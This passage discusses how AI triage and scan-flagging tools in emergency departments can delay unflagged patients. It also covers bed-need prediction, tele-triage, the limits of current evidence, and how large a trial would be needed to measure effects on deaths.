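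The last column of the table includes patients with urgent conditions that the tool isn't designed to detect. A tool that detects only blocked arteries usually won't flag a patient with a brain infection, who would then wait 109 minutes instead of 90 in the busiest department. Adding tools for other conditions can further lengthen the wait for patients who remain unflagged. If several tools together flag half of all scans in the department that is busy 80% of the time, unflagged patients wait 73 minutes instead of 40.

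An extension called multi-QuCAD calculates the effects of several tools at once. For brain scans, it showed that AI tools can greatly reduce waits for the conditions they target while substantially delaying the diagnosis of other urgent conditions. Compared with giving all flagged conditions the same priority, ranking them by urgency usually saves more time for the most urgent one but causes longer delays for patients lower in the order, who may also need prompt treatment.

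A tool at the triage desk can cause the same kind of harm. The one that Taylor and colleagues studied predicts whether a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or hospital admission. A health worker with a needle-stick injury is unlikely to need any of these, so the tool could well recommend a low priority even though preventive treatment has to start soon. Unless the nurse overrules that recommendation, the health worker will wait behind patients who are more likely to need those kinds of care.

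### Sorting by who needs a bed

A department may also be able to shorten stays by predicting something other than urgency, such as which patients will need a bed.

Two patients can be equally urgent when only one needs a bed. A man with a cut hand can have it stitched in a chair, while a woman with severe back pain may need a bed for several hours. If staff know this early, they can treat the man without waiting for a bed and keep the next free one for her. Both may then start treatment sooner, whereas changing their order in a single queue would help one but delay the other.

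A prediction of this kind is useful even if it contains no information about who is in danger, but a shorter average stay isn't evidence that a department has become better at finding its sickest patients. Some of the 15.6-minute reduction that Taylor and colleagues attributed to their tool may have come from treating more patients in areas where they didn't need a bed. Reporting waits by severity would help to distinguish gains due to better use of beds from gains due to better recognition of urgent patients.

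Tele-triage, in which a clinician assesses patients from elsewhere, can also save time. Ashour and El-Banna summarise studies in which it reduced the time to clinical assessment by 15% to 40% and the share of patients who left without being seen by 2 to 8 percentage points. Unlike reordering the queue, tele-triage can bring in clinicians from outside the department.

### How far the evidence reaches

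| Evidence | Last step measured | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, AI advice at triage | Departure from the emergency department | No random allocation or later follow-up |
| Boğa, three triage methods | Death in the emergency department | Inconsistent methods and results |
| Woznitza and colleagues, chest X-rays | Start of cancer treatment | Primary care patients, with no survival results |
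| Stanford simulation, reported by DI Europe | CT result available | Simulated queue |
| Thompson and colleagues, QuCAD | Radiologist reads the scan | Calculated waits, which depend on the assumptions |

Measuring the effect on deaths would take a very large trial. Suppose 1% of emergency patients die soon after arrival and a tool prevents one in ten of those deaths, reducing the rate to 0.9%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 148,000 patients in each group, nearly 300,000 in all. It would need more if researchers randomised whole days, because patients who come on the same day share the same staff and crowding.

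A smaller trial could measure the time to a treatment already supported by good evidence, such as reopening a blocked heart artery. If patients with blocked arteries reached the catheter room 20 minutes sooner on days when the tool was on, researchers could use what cardiologists already know about delay to estimate the benefit. The trial would also have to record waits and deterioration among everyone else in the queue, because the tool could harm patients it moved back.
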